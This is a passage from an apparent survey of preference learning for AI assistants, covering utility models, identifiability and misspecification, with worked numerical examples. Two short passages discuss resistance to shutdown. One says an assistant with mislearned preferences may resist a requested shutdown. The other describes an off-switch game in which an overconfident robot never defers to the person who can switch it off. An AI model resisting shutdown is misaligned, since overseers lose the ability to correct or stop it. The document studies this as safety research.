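Among the utility functions, substitutes fitted best in all four substitutes scenarios, and complements fitted best in three of the four complements scenarios. In the three Cobb-Douglas scenarios, Cobb-Douglas fitted worse than substitutes in two and tied with complements in the third. Participants evidently distinguished complements from the other utility functions, but there is no sign that they distinguished Cobb-Douglas from substitutes.

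It is also unclear whether participants were calculating utilities at all. The better heuristic had a higher correlation than the best utility function in seven scenarios, the same in two and a lower one in two. But participants' judgments grew stronger or weaker as the quantities changed, which supports the utility models, because a heuristic only predicts which option is preferred, not how strongly. Bergen and colleagues suggested testing the two explanations with bundles of different sizes, since the utility models favour bigger bundles and the heuristics sometimes do not.

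The experiment tested how people infer someone else's preferences, so it is only indirect evidence about the preferences themselves. Bergen and colleagues also gave the model the appropriate type of function in advance. They did not try to explain how an observer knows that wheels and frames are complements, and an assistant would need some way to get that knowledge.

### When one preference depends on another

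What a person wants from one attribute often depends on the value of another. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a diner who prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and who wants white wine with the fish soup but red with the vegetable soup. A weighted sum cannot represent these preferences, because white wine would need both a higher and a lower weight than red.

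A CP-net, or conditional preference network, stores statements of this kind. For each attribute, the person names the other attributes that affect their preference about it, and ranks its values for each combination of those attributes' values. Every ranking holds *ceteris paribus* (all else being equal). Someone who says a round table is better than a square one is comparing tables of the same height, wood and price, and may well prefer a cheap square table to an expensive round one.

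The diner's three statements are enough to rank all four dinners, from best to worst: fish soup with white wine, fish with red, vegetable with red, and vegetable with white. Other sets of statements leave some options unranked. Boutilier and colleagues also describe someone who prefers black to white for both jacket and trousers. If the all-black combination is unavailable, these preferences don't determine whether a black jacket with white trousers is better than the reverse. Preferences can also be hard to compute with. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) reports that one common query about a CP-net takes time proportional to the size of the net. Another is NP-hard even when no chain of dependencies loops back on itself, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

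Multi-attribute utility theory, the branch of decision analysis that deals with outcomes of several parts, has three conditions for when an attribute can be considered separately. From weakest to strongest, they are:

- **Preferential independence:** the person ranks the values of one attribute in the same way whatever the others are. The diner's wine fails this test. So do bicycle wheels, since two wheels are no better than none until there is a frame.
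- **Utility independence:** the same holds for gambles over that attribute.
- **Additive independence:** only the separate odds for each attribute matter, and not which values occur together. Utility is a sum of one function per attribute exactly when this holds.

Suppose one coin toss gives either 1 day each of beach and cruise or 9 days of each, and a second gives either 1 beach day and 9 cruise days or 9 beach days and 1 cruise day. Both tosses offer an even chance of 1 or 9 beach days and an even chance of 1 or 9 cruise days, so someone with an additive utility is indifferent between them. With the Cobb-Douglas function and α at 1/2, the first toss has an expected utility of 5 and the second has 3.

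A weighted sum could still rank holidays that are certain if its features were the logarithms of the numbers of days, because $\alpha\log A+(1-\alpha)\log B$ puts them in the same order as the Cobb-Douglas formula. But that sum would get the coin tosses wrong. For the wine and the bicycle, no rescaling of individual attributes would make a weighted sum work.

The sum of smaller functions that Chajewska and colleagues considered is an example of *generalized additive independence*, or GAI, in which the groups of attributes may overlap. In the notation of *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016),

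$$U(x)=\sum_{S\in\mathcal{S}}u_S(x_S)$$

where each $S$ is a group and $x_S$ is the part of the outcome that belongs to it. Groups of one attribute give the ordinary additive model, while a single group of everything imposes no structure at all. With ten yes-or-no attributes, a full list needs 1,024 utilities, but nine groups of two neighbouring attributes need only 36 numbers. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, showed that an undirected graph can represent conditional additive independence perfectly. If every path between two attributes passes through certain others, the two are additively independent once those others are fixed.

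The groups must be large enough. The person with the black jacket prefers a red shirt when the jacket and trousers match and a white one when they do not. If utility were a sum over pairs of garments, the advantage of a red shirt over a white one would be a number that depends on the colour of the jacket plus a number that depends on the colour of the trousers. The sum of these advantages over the two matching combinations would then equal the sum over the two mismatched ones. But the first sum has to be positive and the second negative, so the utility function needs a group that contains all three garments.

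Overlapping groups also make it harder to ask questions. If wine belongs to one group with soup and another with the main course, a designer can add 5 to every red-wine entry in the first group and subtract 5 from every red-wine entry in the second without changing any total. The entries have no meaning on their own, so a person cannot sensibly report them. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) rewrites the function so that each number has a definite interpretation. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) reports that additive models were still by far the most common in practice. Using them may often do little harm. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* assumes that preferences about each attribute do not reverse, because they rarely do in real decision problems.

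One preference that does reverse is whether a person wants the assistant switched off, which depends on whether they have just told it to shut down. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that if the preference data omit that instruction, the assistant learns a fixed preference for whichever outcome was more common in the data. It will then either resist a shutdown the person asked for or cause one nobody wanted.

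### Goals made of parts

Outside settings such as menus and wardrobes, the assistant isn't given a list of attributes. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent single-player games in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys. They collected 98 games and translated each by hand into a short program that calculates a score from a record of someone's play.

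The games showed strong regularities that belong in a prior. Participants mostly threw balls and stacked blocks. A few threw blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls or throw the laptop. Parts also recurred across games, and the five most common of 126 structures made up 47.5% of all occurrences. But half of the structures appeared only once. A list of familiar parts would have covered most of what participants said but missed something in many of the more inventive games.

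The programs also had structure that belongs in the utility function. One game awarded points for throwing a block from the rug onto the desk, provided the player did not step off the rug or break anything on the desk. A perfect throw from the wrong place scored nothing, so the score was not a sum of separate points for the throw, the rug and the unbroken objects.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that a reward the assistant adds up step by step can express rules about what must happen first, or throughout, only if each state records all the relevant history, such as whether the player has left the rug or what someone promised last week. The paper recommends formalisms with built-in notions of time, including reward machines and temporal logics, which have operators such as "until".

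Davidson and colleagues asked for playful, scorable games, which probably led to more elaborate rules than a request to tidy the same room would have. But an everyday instruction like "put the cake in once the oven is hot" has the same form as the rule about the rug.

### Choices that depend on what else is on offer

So far, an option's value has depended only on its own features. Under the Boltzmann model, the odds of choosing one option over another also don't depend on which other options are available, a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

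Suppose a customer likes cocoa and vanilla equally, and the shop starts to stock a second, identical brand of cocoa. The Boltzmann model gives each of the three items a probability of one third. A real customer might choose the flavour first, taking vanilla half the time and each brand of cocoa a quarter of the time. An assistant that fits the Boltzmann model to those choices will infer that the customer prefers vanilla, because they take it twice as often as either brand of cocoa.

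The human model is wrong here. Random-utility models, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention as an alternative, add a random term to each option's utility and assume that the person chooses the option with the highest total. If the random terms for the two brands of cocoa rise and fall together, the new brand takes customers mainly from the old one.

Sometimes the preference itself depends on which options are available. In a standard example from economics, a polite guest never takes the largest slice of cake. She takes the small slice when offered a small and a medium one, but takes the medium slice when there is also a large one. No fixed ranking of slices explains both choices. A utility function over both the slice she takes and what she leaves for others does explain them, so an assistant can represent her preferences if its outcomes include the slices she turned down.

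### When neither option is better

All the utility functions above give every option a number, so any two options are either equal or ranked. Decision theorists call this property *completeness*. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that people's preferences often lack it, using Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. Even if he knew exactly what each choice would achieve, he might not find either one better.

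Someone who has no preference between two options may value them equally, but the *small improvement test* can rule this out. Suppose someone has no preference between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. If they valued the two equally, a small discount on Lisbon would make them choose Lisbon. If they prefer the discounted Lisbon trip to the original but still cannot rank it against Barcelona, the two cities are *incommensurable* for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people do have incomplete preferences, so utility functions can at best approximate them.

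Choices alone do not reveal such gaps. Wang notes that a person who books Lisbon may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it while deliberating, in which case the act of choosing partly created the preference. A "cannot compare" button would help only if people could distinguish incommensurability from indifference and from knowing too little about the cities, and Wang doubts that most could.

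### Is there a true utility function to infer?

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, and concludes that "there is no right weighting to know". If so, an assistant that collects evidence about a person's true weights is looking for something that does not exist, and it grows more confident only because its model assumes that such weights exist.

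Wang describes a minority position, *epistemicism*, which holds that hard choices are hard only because people do not know which option is better. On that view, there is a true θ after all, and the mistake is to assume that the person knows it.

Wang offers a more constructive reply, accepting the premise and replacing the single utility function with a set of them. He takes the idea from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who count two options as incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. Wang's proposed assistant has several reward models with slightly different weights, and it prefers one option to another only when every model ranks that option higher.

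Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for affordability and 4 for architecture, while Barcelona scores 4 for affordability and 8 for architecture. A discount then raises Lisbon's affordability score to 9. Any weight on affordability from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible, and the remaining weight goes to architecture.

| Weight on affordability | Lisbon | Lisbon with discount | Barcelona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
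| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 5.6 |

Every weighting ranks the discounted Lisbon trip above the original one. With or without the discount, some weightings rank Lisbon above Barcelona and others rank it below, as the small improvement test requires. Once Lisbon's affordability exceeds 10, every weighting ranks Lisbon higher. An assistant that treated the same weights as guesses about one true weight would average them to 0.5 and book Lisbon as soon as the discount appeared. It might also ask the person which weight is correct, even though no single weight is.

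Wang presents this as a conceptual proposal and does not test it. Benavoli and colleagues work out the mathematics of a related model, in which a person has two utilities, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, and must choose even when these conflict. Each time, she draws a fresh weight for $\nu_1$ from a distribution with mean $t$ and a strength $s$ that controls how little it varies. If option $x$ beats option $y$ by $\Delta_1$ on one utility and $\Delta_2$ on the other, the probability that she chooses $x$ is approximately

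$$\Phi\left(\frac{t\Delta_1+(1-t)\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1-\Delta_2|}\right),\qquad \tau=\sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{s}}$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take $t=0.5$ and $s=100$. Discounted Lisbon beats Barcelona by 5 on affordability and loses by 4 on architecture, an average advantage of 0.5, and she chooses it about 87% of the time. If one hotel beat another by 0.5 on both counts, the average advantage would be the same, but she would choose it every time. A Boltzmann model applied to the average utility would predict the same probability in both cases.

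An assistant that expects a single utility will see this person as error-prone although she has made no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues show the danger of this with a game in which a robot can act, do nothing, or defer to a person who can switch it off. A robot that is certain of the person's utility and sees her as error-prone never does best by deferring. If the person may call options incomparable, and the robot keeps her utilities separate, then deferring to a rational person is never dominated by the alternatives. The robot may still be undecided about whether to defer, so this guarantee is weaker than the one in the game with one utility, where an uncertain robot always does best by deferring to a rational person.

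Spizzirri replies that using a set of utilities only postpones the problem, because the assistant must still choose one option when it acts. It can do so only by adopting a weighting after all, picking arbitrarily, or asking the person, which is impractical if it has to ask every time.

The rejoinder is right that a set of utilities does not always determine what to do, but this is a smaller problem than it seems. The assistant can discard the many options that lose under every permissible weighting without choosing a weighting itself. An arbitrary pick among the rest is harmless when the stakes are as low as in Wang's choice of holiday. For a decision like the student's, which is rare and allows time to think, asking is practical. The difficult cases are both serious and too quick for a question, such as how a self-driving car should distribute risk, and they require someone to choose a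 weighting in advance.

A series of individually harmless picks can leave a person worse off. An assistant that holds a discounted Lisbon booking might swap it for Barcelona, since neither is better, and later swap Barcelona for Lisbon at full price for the same reason. The person would end up with a trip that is worse than the original booking under every weighting. To prevent this, the assistant has to remember what it has given up and refuse any swap that leaves the person with something worse than an option it gave up.

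## What can a person's choices reveal in principle?

Even if an assistant's hypothesis space contains exactly what a person wants, the person's choices may not be enough to find it. Two values of θ may predict the same behaviour in every situation the assistant can observe. In that case, their relative odds stay the same as in the prior, however many observations the assistant makes. A preference is *identifiable* from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would leave only one possibility. When it is not identifiable, the assistant needs a different kind of data or a further assumption.

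### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a customer gets a reward of 1 for checking out with cocoa and 0 for everything else. A second customer gets 0.9 for picking up cocoa, loses 0.1 for each step spent carrying it, loses 1 for putting it back, and gets nothing at the checkout. For both of them, picking up cocoa and going straight to the checkout is worth 0.9, and picking it up and putting it back is worth 0. Every other trip through the shop also has the same value for both, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them shop.

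The second reward is the first one after *potential shaping*. This means choosing a number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, with 0 for states in which the task is over, and changing the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

In the example, Φ is 1 while the cart contains cocoa and 0 otherwise. When the customer leaves a state, they lose whatever they gained by entering it.

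*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which changes to a reward leave each kind of data unchanged. The results assume finitely many states and actions, unlimited data, and an assistant that knows exactly how the data arise, including the value of β.

| Kind of data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
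|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour, including all actions that tie for best | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Potential shaping, and redistribution among the possible outcomes of an action |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting state, and changes to steps that can never be reached |
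| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of pieces of trajectories | Only changes to impossible steps |

Potential shaping is mostly harmless because it never changes which policies are best. An assistant that learned the second customer's reward would still buy the cocoa.

Shifting probability among outcomes is more dangerous. Suppose a bakery sells a surprise box that is equally likely to contain a chocolate cake or a vanilla one. A customer might value chocolate at 1 and vanilla at 0, or the reverse. Either way, the box is worth 0.5 to the customer, who will buy it equally often. If the bakery starts putting chocolate in 90% of the boxes, the new box is worth 0.9 under the first set of values and 0.1 under the second. Values of 6 for chocolate and −5 for vanilla would fit the old purchases equally well, but would make the new box worth 4.9.

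Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. Wherever an action's outcome probabilities differ between two environments, a reward that perfectly fits a person's behaviour in one can give that action any expected value in the other. Their proof requires the reward to depend on the action's outcome. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, the problem does not arise, but then the model cannot represent a customer who cares which cake is in the box.

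Different data can also resolve the ambiguity. The assistant could ask whether the customer would rather open a box with chocolate or one with vanilla, or watch purchases of both kinds of box. If the old box is worth 0.5 and the new one 0.9, chocolate must be worth 1 and vanilla 0. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two sources always reduces ambiguity when each rules out something the other does not. But most sources from a single environment leave similar ambiguities, so the researchers suggest collecting data from several environments.

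Mistakes can also be informative. Someone who prefers chocolate cake to vanilla and vanilla to bread, and never makes mistakes, may reveal only that order. If the person instead follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, and picks chocolate over vanilla 73% of the time and chocolate over bread 88% of the time, the gaps in reward are 1 and 2. A guaranteed vanilla cake is then exactly as good as an even chance of chocolate or bread. Skalse and colleagues point out that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each comparison many times. A person who never makes mistakes can still reveal the relative sizes of the gaps through choices between gambles, like the ones Chajewska and colleagues used.

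### Preferences or a way of planning?

These results all assume that the assistant knows how the person turns preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They described a person as a pair $(p,R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and the *planner* $p$ turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and bad habits.

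A customer who always buys cocoa could like it and choose well, dislike it and always choose the worst option, or have no preference and buy it out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy is enough.

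The theorem holds even when the assistant has perfect knowledge of the environment and of what the person would do in every state, so further observation could not help. Moving the person to new environments resolved the ambiguity for the surprise box, but it would not necessarily do so here. Asking the customer does not avoid the theorem either, because an answer is one more action, and the assistant has to assume something about how answers relate to wants.

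Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual way to choose among too many, favours the wrong ones. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair of planner and reward. Any pair must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and some absurd pairs contain almost nothing else. One such pair combines a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each state, and 0 for anything else, with a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. The results require a programming language in which basic operations, such as finding a maximum or reversing a sign, are short.

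Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a *realistic* account of a person is longer than these absurd ones, and they use anchoring as an example. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to include the size of every such effect, so the conjecture is plausible. The most troubling result holds even if the conjecture is false. Any explanation gives the same behaviour if the sign of the reward is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. This change adds only two minus signs, so an assistant cannot use simplicity to determine whether a customer loves cocoa or hates it.

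Resolving the ambiguity takes a *normative assumption*, which is a claim about the planner or the reward that behaviour alone cannot establish. The Boltzmann model with a known β is one, and it leaves only the ambiguities in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it too strong, because people's biases are systematic and a wrong assumption can badly mislead an assistant. They hope for a weaker one, and note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which requires shared assumptions of this kind. Designers can therefore still try to infer preferences despite the theorem, but one who claims to have learned a person's preferences "from behaviour alone" has made an assumption about planning without noticing.

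### Why three options can reveal more than two

Even with a suitable human model, the form of the question can hide structure in people's preferences. Suppose all six rankings of three options, A, B and C, are equally common in one population. In another, half the people rank them A > B > C and the other half C > B > A.

| Choice | All six rankings equally common | Half A > B > C, half C > B > A |
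|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B over C | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A over C | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A as best of three | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| B as best of three | 1/3 | 0 |
| C as best of three | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Surveying people about one pair each would give the same results in both populations, no matter how many people took part. Asking them to pick the best of three would quickly tell the populations apart, because nobody in the second population ever picks B.

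The difference matters when an assistant meets someone new. If that person picks A over B, three rankings remain possible in the first population. Only one of them puts B above C, so the chance that the person prefers B to C is 1/3. In the second population, the person is certain to prefer B to C. The pairwise survey would not have revealed any of this structure.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, turned this into a general result for the *correlated probit model*, a random-utility model like the one that could handle two brands of cocoa. In this model, a person's utilities for $n$ options come from a multivariate normal distribution with means μ and covariances Σ. The covariances describe which tastes go together. Adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes a choice, so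 Cherapanamjeri and colleagues fixed the overall level and scale in advance.

They proved that for three or more options, infinitely many pairs of μ and Σ give exactly the same pairwise choices. The clearest case is when all the means are equal, because every pair then splits 50/50 whatever the covariances are. Best-of-three choices remove the ambiguity. Together with pairwise choices, they give the probability of every full ranking by subtraction:

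$$P(A>B>C)=P(B>C)-P(B\text{ is best of three})$$

For the populations in the table, this correctly gives 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 and 1/2 − 0 = 1/2. The six ranking probabilities determine μ and Σ for three options, and overlapping triples determine them for any larger number of options. The proof requires Σ to have no redundancy beyond the fixed level. This excludes the second population in the table, but not populations very close to it.

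The result also depends on treating each choice as a separate draw from the population. If the survey asked everyone about two pairs and kept each person's answers together, the data would show that everyone in the second population who picks A over B also picks B over C. Linking each person's answers is therefore another way to tell the two populations apart, which matters when an assistant uses other people's data to help one person.

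Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also built an estimator that estimates the covariances for selected triples and combines them. To estimate every entry of μ and Σ to within ε, it needs a number of three-way rankings that grows roughly as $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, and they proved that no method can do much better in terms of $n$ and ε. The bound also includes a factor of $\gamma^{-24}$, where γ is the smallest probability of any ranking of any three options. Three options have six possible rankings, so γ is at most 1/6 and this factor is at least $4.7\times10^{18}$. The theorem shows how the amount of data grows, but designers can't use it to decide how much to collect.

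In experiments, each model received a person's ranking of four items and had to predict which of two other items the person preferred. On simulated people with equal average utilities and strong correlations, a probit model trained on three-way choices was right 79% of the time, while one trained on pairs did no better than chance. A method that tracked individual users reached 78%.

Real data gave much weaker results. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested 16 combinations of dataset and settings, using sushi rankings, joke ratings, and film ratings from Netflix and MovieLens. Three-way training beat pairwise training in all 16, by one to five percentage points. But a logit model, which ignores correlations, tied with the three-way model in 14 of them. The three-way model was two points better in one sushi dataset and one point worse in one film dataset. In these datasets, differences in the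 items' overall popularity explain most of what a model can predict.

Correlations were more useful for choosing a set of options. The best two-item sushi menu under the logit model was two kinds of tuna, which appeal to much the same people. The three-way model paired one kind of tuna with sea urchin, which divides opinion, and that menu included more people's favourite.

### Close calls

People can also reveal more through their choices when they don't know what will happen. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, so letting that traveller go reveals nothing about the person who decides. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people will decide differently depending on how they weigh public health against individual freedom. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) uses this example to introduce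 its analysis of *inverse decision theory*, a method for inferring how a person weighs different kinds of mistake.

In this setting, a person sees some information $x$ and makes a yes-or-no decision with a correct answer. A wrong yes carries a loss of $c$ and a wrong no carries a loss of $1-c$. The best rule is to say yes whenever the probability $q(x)$ that yes is correct is at least $c$. A doctor who treats patients for a heart attack once the probability reaches 20% has a $c$ of 0.2, and so considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

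An assistant that knows $q(x)$ for each patient can find $c$ by looking for the point where the doctor's decisions switch. To get within ε of $c$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to observe

$$m\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ is roughly the density of cases near the switching point. If every value of $q$ between 0 and 1 is equally common, 74 decisions are enough to find $c$ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the switching point are a tenth as common, it takes 738. If every case is clear-cut, no number of decisions is enough. Laidlaw and Russell also proved that no method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor.

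The approach still works with some kinds of bad decision-making. A doctor in a hurry might consider only blood pressure and heart rate. If the assistant knows this, the same formula holds with probabilities based on those two measurements. If the assistant doesn't know which information the doctor ignores, it can still find $c$ under some technical conditions, but the number of decisions it needs grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$.

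This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because Laidlaw and Russell make the normative assumption that the doctor makes the best possible use of whatever information he or she considers. If the assistant assumes only that the doctor's decisions are close to the best ones overall, $c$ is no longer identifiable.

The harder condition to meet in practice is that the assistant must know the probabilities and the doctor must act on the same ones. A doctor who overestimates the risk of a heart attack will treat the same patients as one who judges the risk correctly but worries more about missing a heart attack. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that the true probabilities are rarely known, and that people may not minimise expected loss at all.

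### A person who is still learning

Someone new to films may not yet know that they like thrillers best, and will try several genres before settling on one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees what such a person chooses but not how much they enjoy it.

They first assumed that the person is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that the average reward the person misses by not always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as the person by always guessing that the person's latest choice is the best one. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the observer misses at most 1 more in total reward than the person does. When there are several states, the observer does the same separately in each, and the total missed reward exceeds the person's by at most 1 per state.

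In general, a person's choices are not guaranteed to reveal anything beyond their preferred action in each state. Suppose one viewer likes only thrillers and another enjoys every genre equally, but both watch thrillers every night from the start. Both are no-regret learners, and their choices are identical. If thrillers became unavailable, an assistant that has observed either viewer for years would have no basis for choosing what to suggest.

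The observer can learn more about a person who keeps making Boltzmann-style mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assumed that the person's estimates of the rewards converge on the true values, while their choices continue to follow the Boltzmann model. Suppose β is 1 and the viewer's choices settle at 60% thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% documentaries. Thrillers are then worth ln 2, or about 0.69, more than comedies, and comedies are worth ln 3, or about 1.10, more than documentaries. The observer can calculate this from the whole viewing history, because the early experiments make up a shrinking share of it. The observer must know β, and the viewer must have tried every genre at least once.

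As with the cake comparisons, an observer learns from the person's mistakes. A no-regret learner may eventually stop choosing inferior options, which would stop revealing how much worse they are, while a Boltzmann learner always keeps choosing them occasionally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues regard perfect Boltzmann choice as unrealistic for people with limited abilities, so their positive result is best read as showing what an observer needs to see. An assistant would learn more if the person sometimes picked their second favourite.

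### A person who acts in order to teach

So far the person has acted as though nobody were watching. In an assistance game, the person knows the assistant is trying to learn. Lazarski and Fisac showed how much difference this knowledge can make in their block-building task.

Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one more. The *side shape* needs both new blocks at the side, while the *tall shape* needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect block loses 1. A person working alone on the side shape would have to place a block at the side. For the tall shape, either position is a good start, so they would choose each half the time.

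Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.2 in the side shape, and the person places a block at the side. Bayes' rule raises the belief to

$$\frac{0.2\times1}{0.2\times1+0.8\times0.5}=\frac13$$

The robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts its own block on top. If the person had placed the first block on top, the robot would only have become more certain of the tall shape. Someone who wants the side shape therefore cannot get it if the robot's initial belief in that shape is below 1/3. Lazarski (2026), in *One Step to Alignment*, stresses that this kind of limit holds no matter how rational the person is. It appears when every action that is best for one goal is also best for another.

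A person who anticipates the robot's inference no longer finds the two positions equally good for the tall shape. Suppose the robot follows a Boltzmann model with β = 1. If the person wants the tall shape and starts on top, the robot becomes certain of the goal, and the expected reward is about 1.76. Starting at the side leaves the robot less certain and lowers the expected reward to 1.32. For the side shape, the side is still the better start, with an expected reward of 0.68, compared with −0.24 for the top. A fully rational person will therefore start on top for the tall shape and at the side for the side shape. A robot that expects this can identify the goal from one block, whatever it believed beforehand. Lazarski and Fisac call the person's behaviour *pedagogic* and the robot's interpretation *pragmatic*.

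They proved that this one round of reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies if the person's best signals for different goals don't overlap and signalling leaves the pair no worse off than if the robot already knew the goal. Their algorithm checks both conditions and takes no longer than planning with a known goal.

The gain depends on the person teaching. If people simply build, those who want the tall shape will start at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then confidently complete the wrong shape. With the beliefs above, it would be wrong in 40% of cases, compared with 20% for a robot that expects no teaching. Lazarski and Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot is still easier to control, because there is always some action that gets the person what they want. That seems a fair defence if people have time to discover the convention, but a weak one for first-time users.

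The conditions also limit how many goals one action can distinguish. Each goal needs its own signal, so there must be at least as many distinguishable actions as goals. Two shapes and two positions meet this requirement, but a single block could not identify one of $10^{400}$ houses. Lazarski and Fisac leave open the case in which several goals share a signal and the person has to narrow them down over several steps.

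## What goes wrong when the assistant's model of the person is wrong?

In the block-building task, the pragmatic robot completes the wrong shape for people who build without trying to teach it, because its designer assumed that they would teach. This is a case of *misspecification*, in which the hypothesis space omits what the person wants or the human model describes their choices badly. Either error can make an assistant more confident in a wrong answer as evidence accumulates.

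### A goal that is missing from the list

Suppose a customer is shopping for an omelette, but the assistant considers only chocolate cake and bread, and starts with a belief of one half in each. The customer takes ten items, all from the refrigerated shelves. Under the assistant's human model, someone making a chocolate cake takes any given item from those shelves with probability 0.30, and someone baking bread does so with probability 0.20. Each item multiplies the odds of cake over bread by 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, so after ten items the odds are

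$$1.5^{10}\approx 57.7$$

or about 58 to 1. The assistant is now 98% sure of chocolate cake and goes to fetch cocoa. Ten more items from the same shelves would raise the odds to more than 3,300 to 1.

If omelette had been on the list, with a probability of 0.90 for each item, it would have beaten cake by $3^{10}$, or 59,049 to 1. The assistant's beliefs don't show this, because Bayes' rule rescales them to sum to 1 and so discards how badly all the goals fit. Two goals that gave each item probabilities of 0.90 and 0.60 would have produced the same 98%.

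The assistant could check what the rule discards. Someone making a chocolate cake should take about three of ten items from the refrigerated shelves, and the chance of all ten is $0.3^{10}$, about 6 in a million. But a designer has to add this check. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) points out that keeping a full probability distribution over goals is not enough, because such methods still treat each human input as evidence about which hypothesis is correct, without testing whether any of them is.

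### Does a longer list help?

*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) tested what a robot gains from considering more possibilities. Simulated people steered a mobile robot across grid maps to a target. The maps had preferred roads, slow zones, busy zones and zones to avoid. Each person had a weight for route length and one for each of the four kinds of zone, and people differed in skill. A route through a zone to avoid could mean that the person did not mind the zone or steered badly, so the robot had to infer the weights and the skill level together.

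One version of the robot used a discrete set of weights, randomly sampled from the 3,124 allowed combinations. It paired each combination with six skill levels and updated its belief in every pair by Bayes' rule. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues scored it by *policy regret*, which measures the difference between the value of each position under the inferred weights and its value under the true ones. With 20 combinations in the set and 20 observed routes, regret was about six times as high when the set lacked the true combination as when it included it.

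They then varied the size of the set from 20 to 100 combinations on a single map. Regret rose with the size of the set when it contained the true combination (a correlation of 0.14) and fell when it did not (−0.12). Different weights can produce the same routes, so a larger set can contain more combinations that are indistinguishable from the true one. If the true combination is absent, a larger set is more likely to contain something close to it.

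Both correlations are statistically significant but very weak, since set size accounts for only about 2% of the variation in regret in one case and 1.4% in the other. The explanation based on closeness is also only partly supported. In an earlier test, sets closer to the truth gave better estimates of the weights (correlation 0.57), but regret was almost unrelated to closeness (0.05). The experiment supports the direction of the trade-off but gives a designer no reason to choose 40 combinations over 80.

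The other version searched the continuous range of weights and skill levels for the combination that best explained the routes. In 100 simulated cases across five maps, the true combination was not among the 20 in the discrete method's set, and after 40 routes that method had about 2.5 times as much regret as the continuous search. The continuous search took about four times as long to run and needed around 20 routes to match the discrete method on every measure.

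However, the continuous search was never tested on a goal missing from its model. The true weights always lay in the range it searched, and both methods included all five features. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues acknowledge that they rely strongly on this assumption. Both methods would have failed for a person who also cared about noise, however finely they divided the five weights.

### Temptation and false beliefs

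A model of a person can fail even if its list of goals is complete. Common models assume that people choose optimally, by the Boltzmann rule, or by a related maximum-entropy rule. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) note that real behaviour is much more complex than any of these, and derive exactly how far it can depart from each model before the inferred reward becomes faulty.

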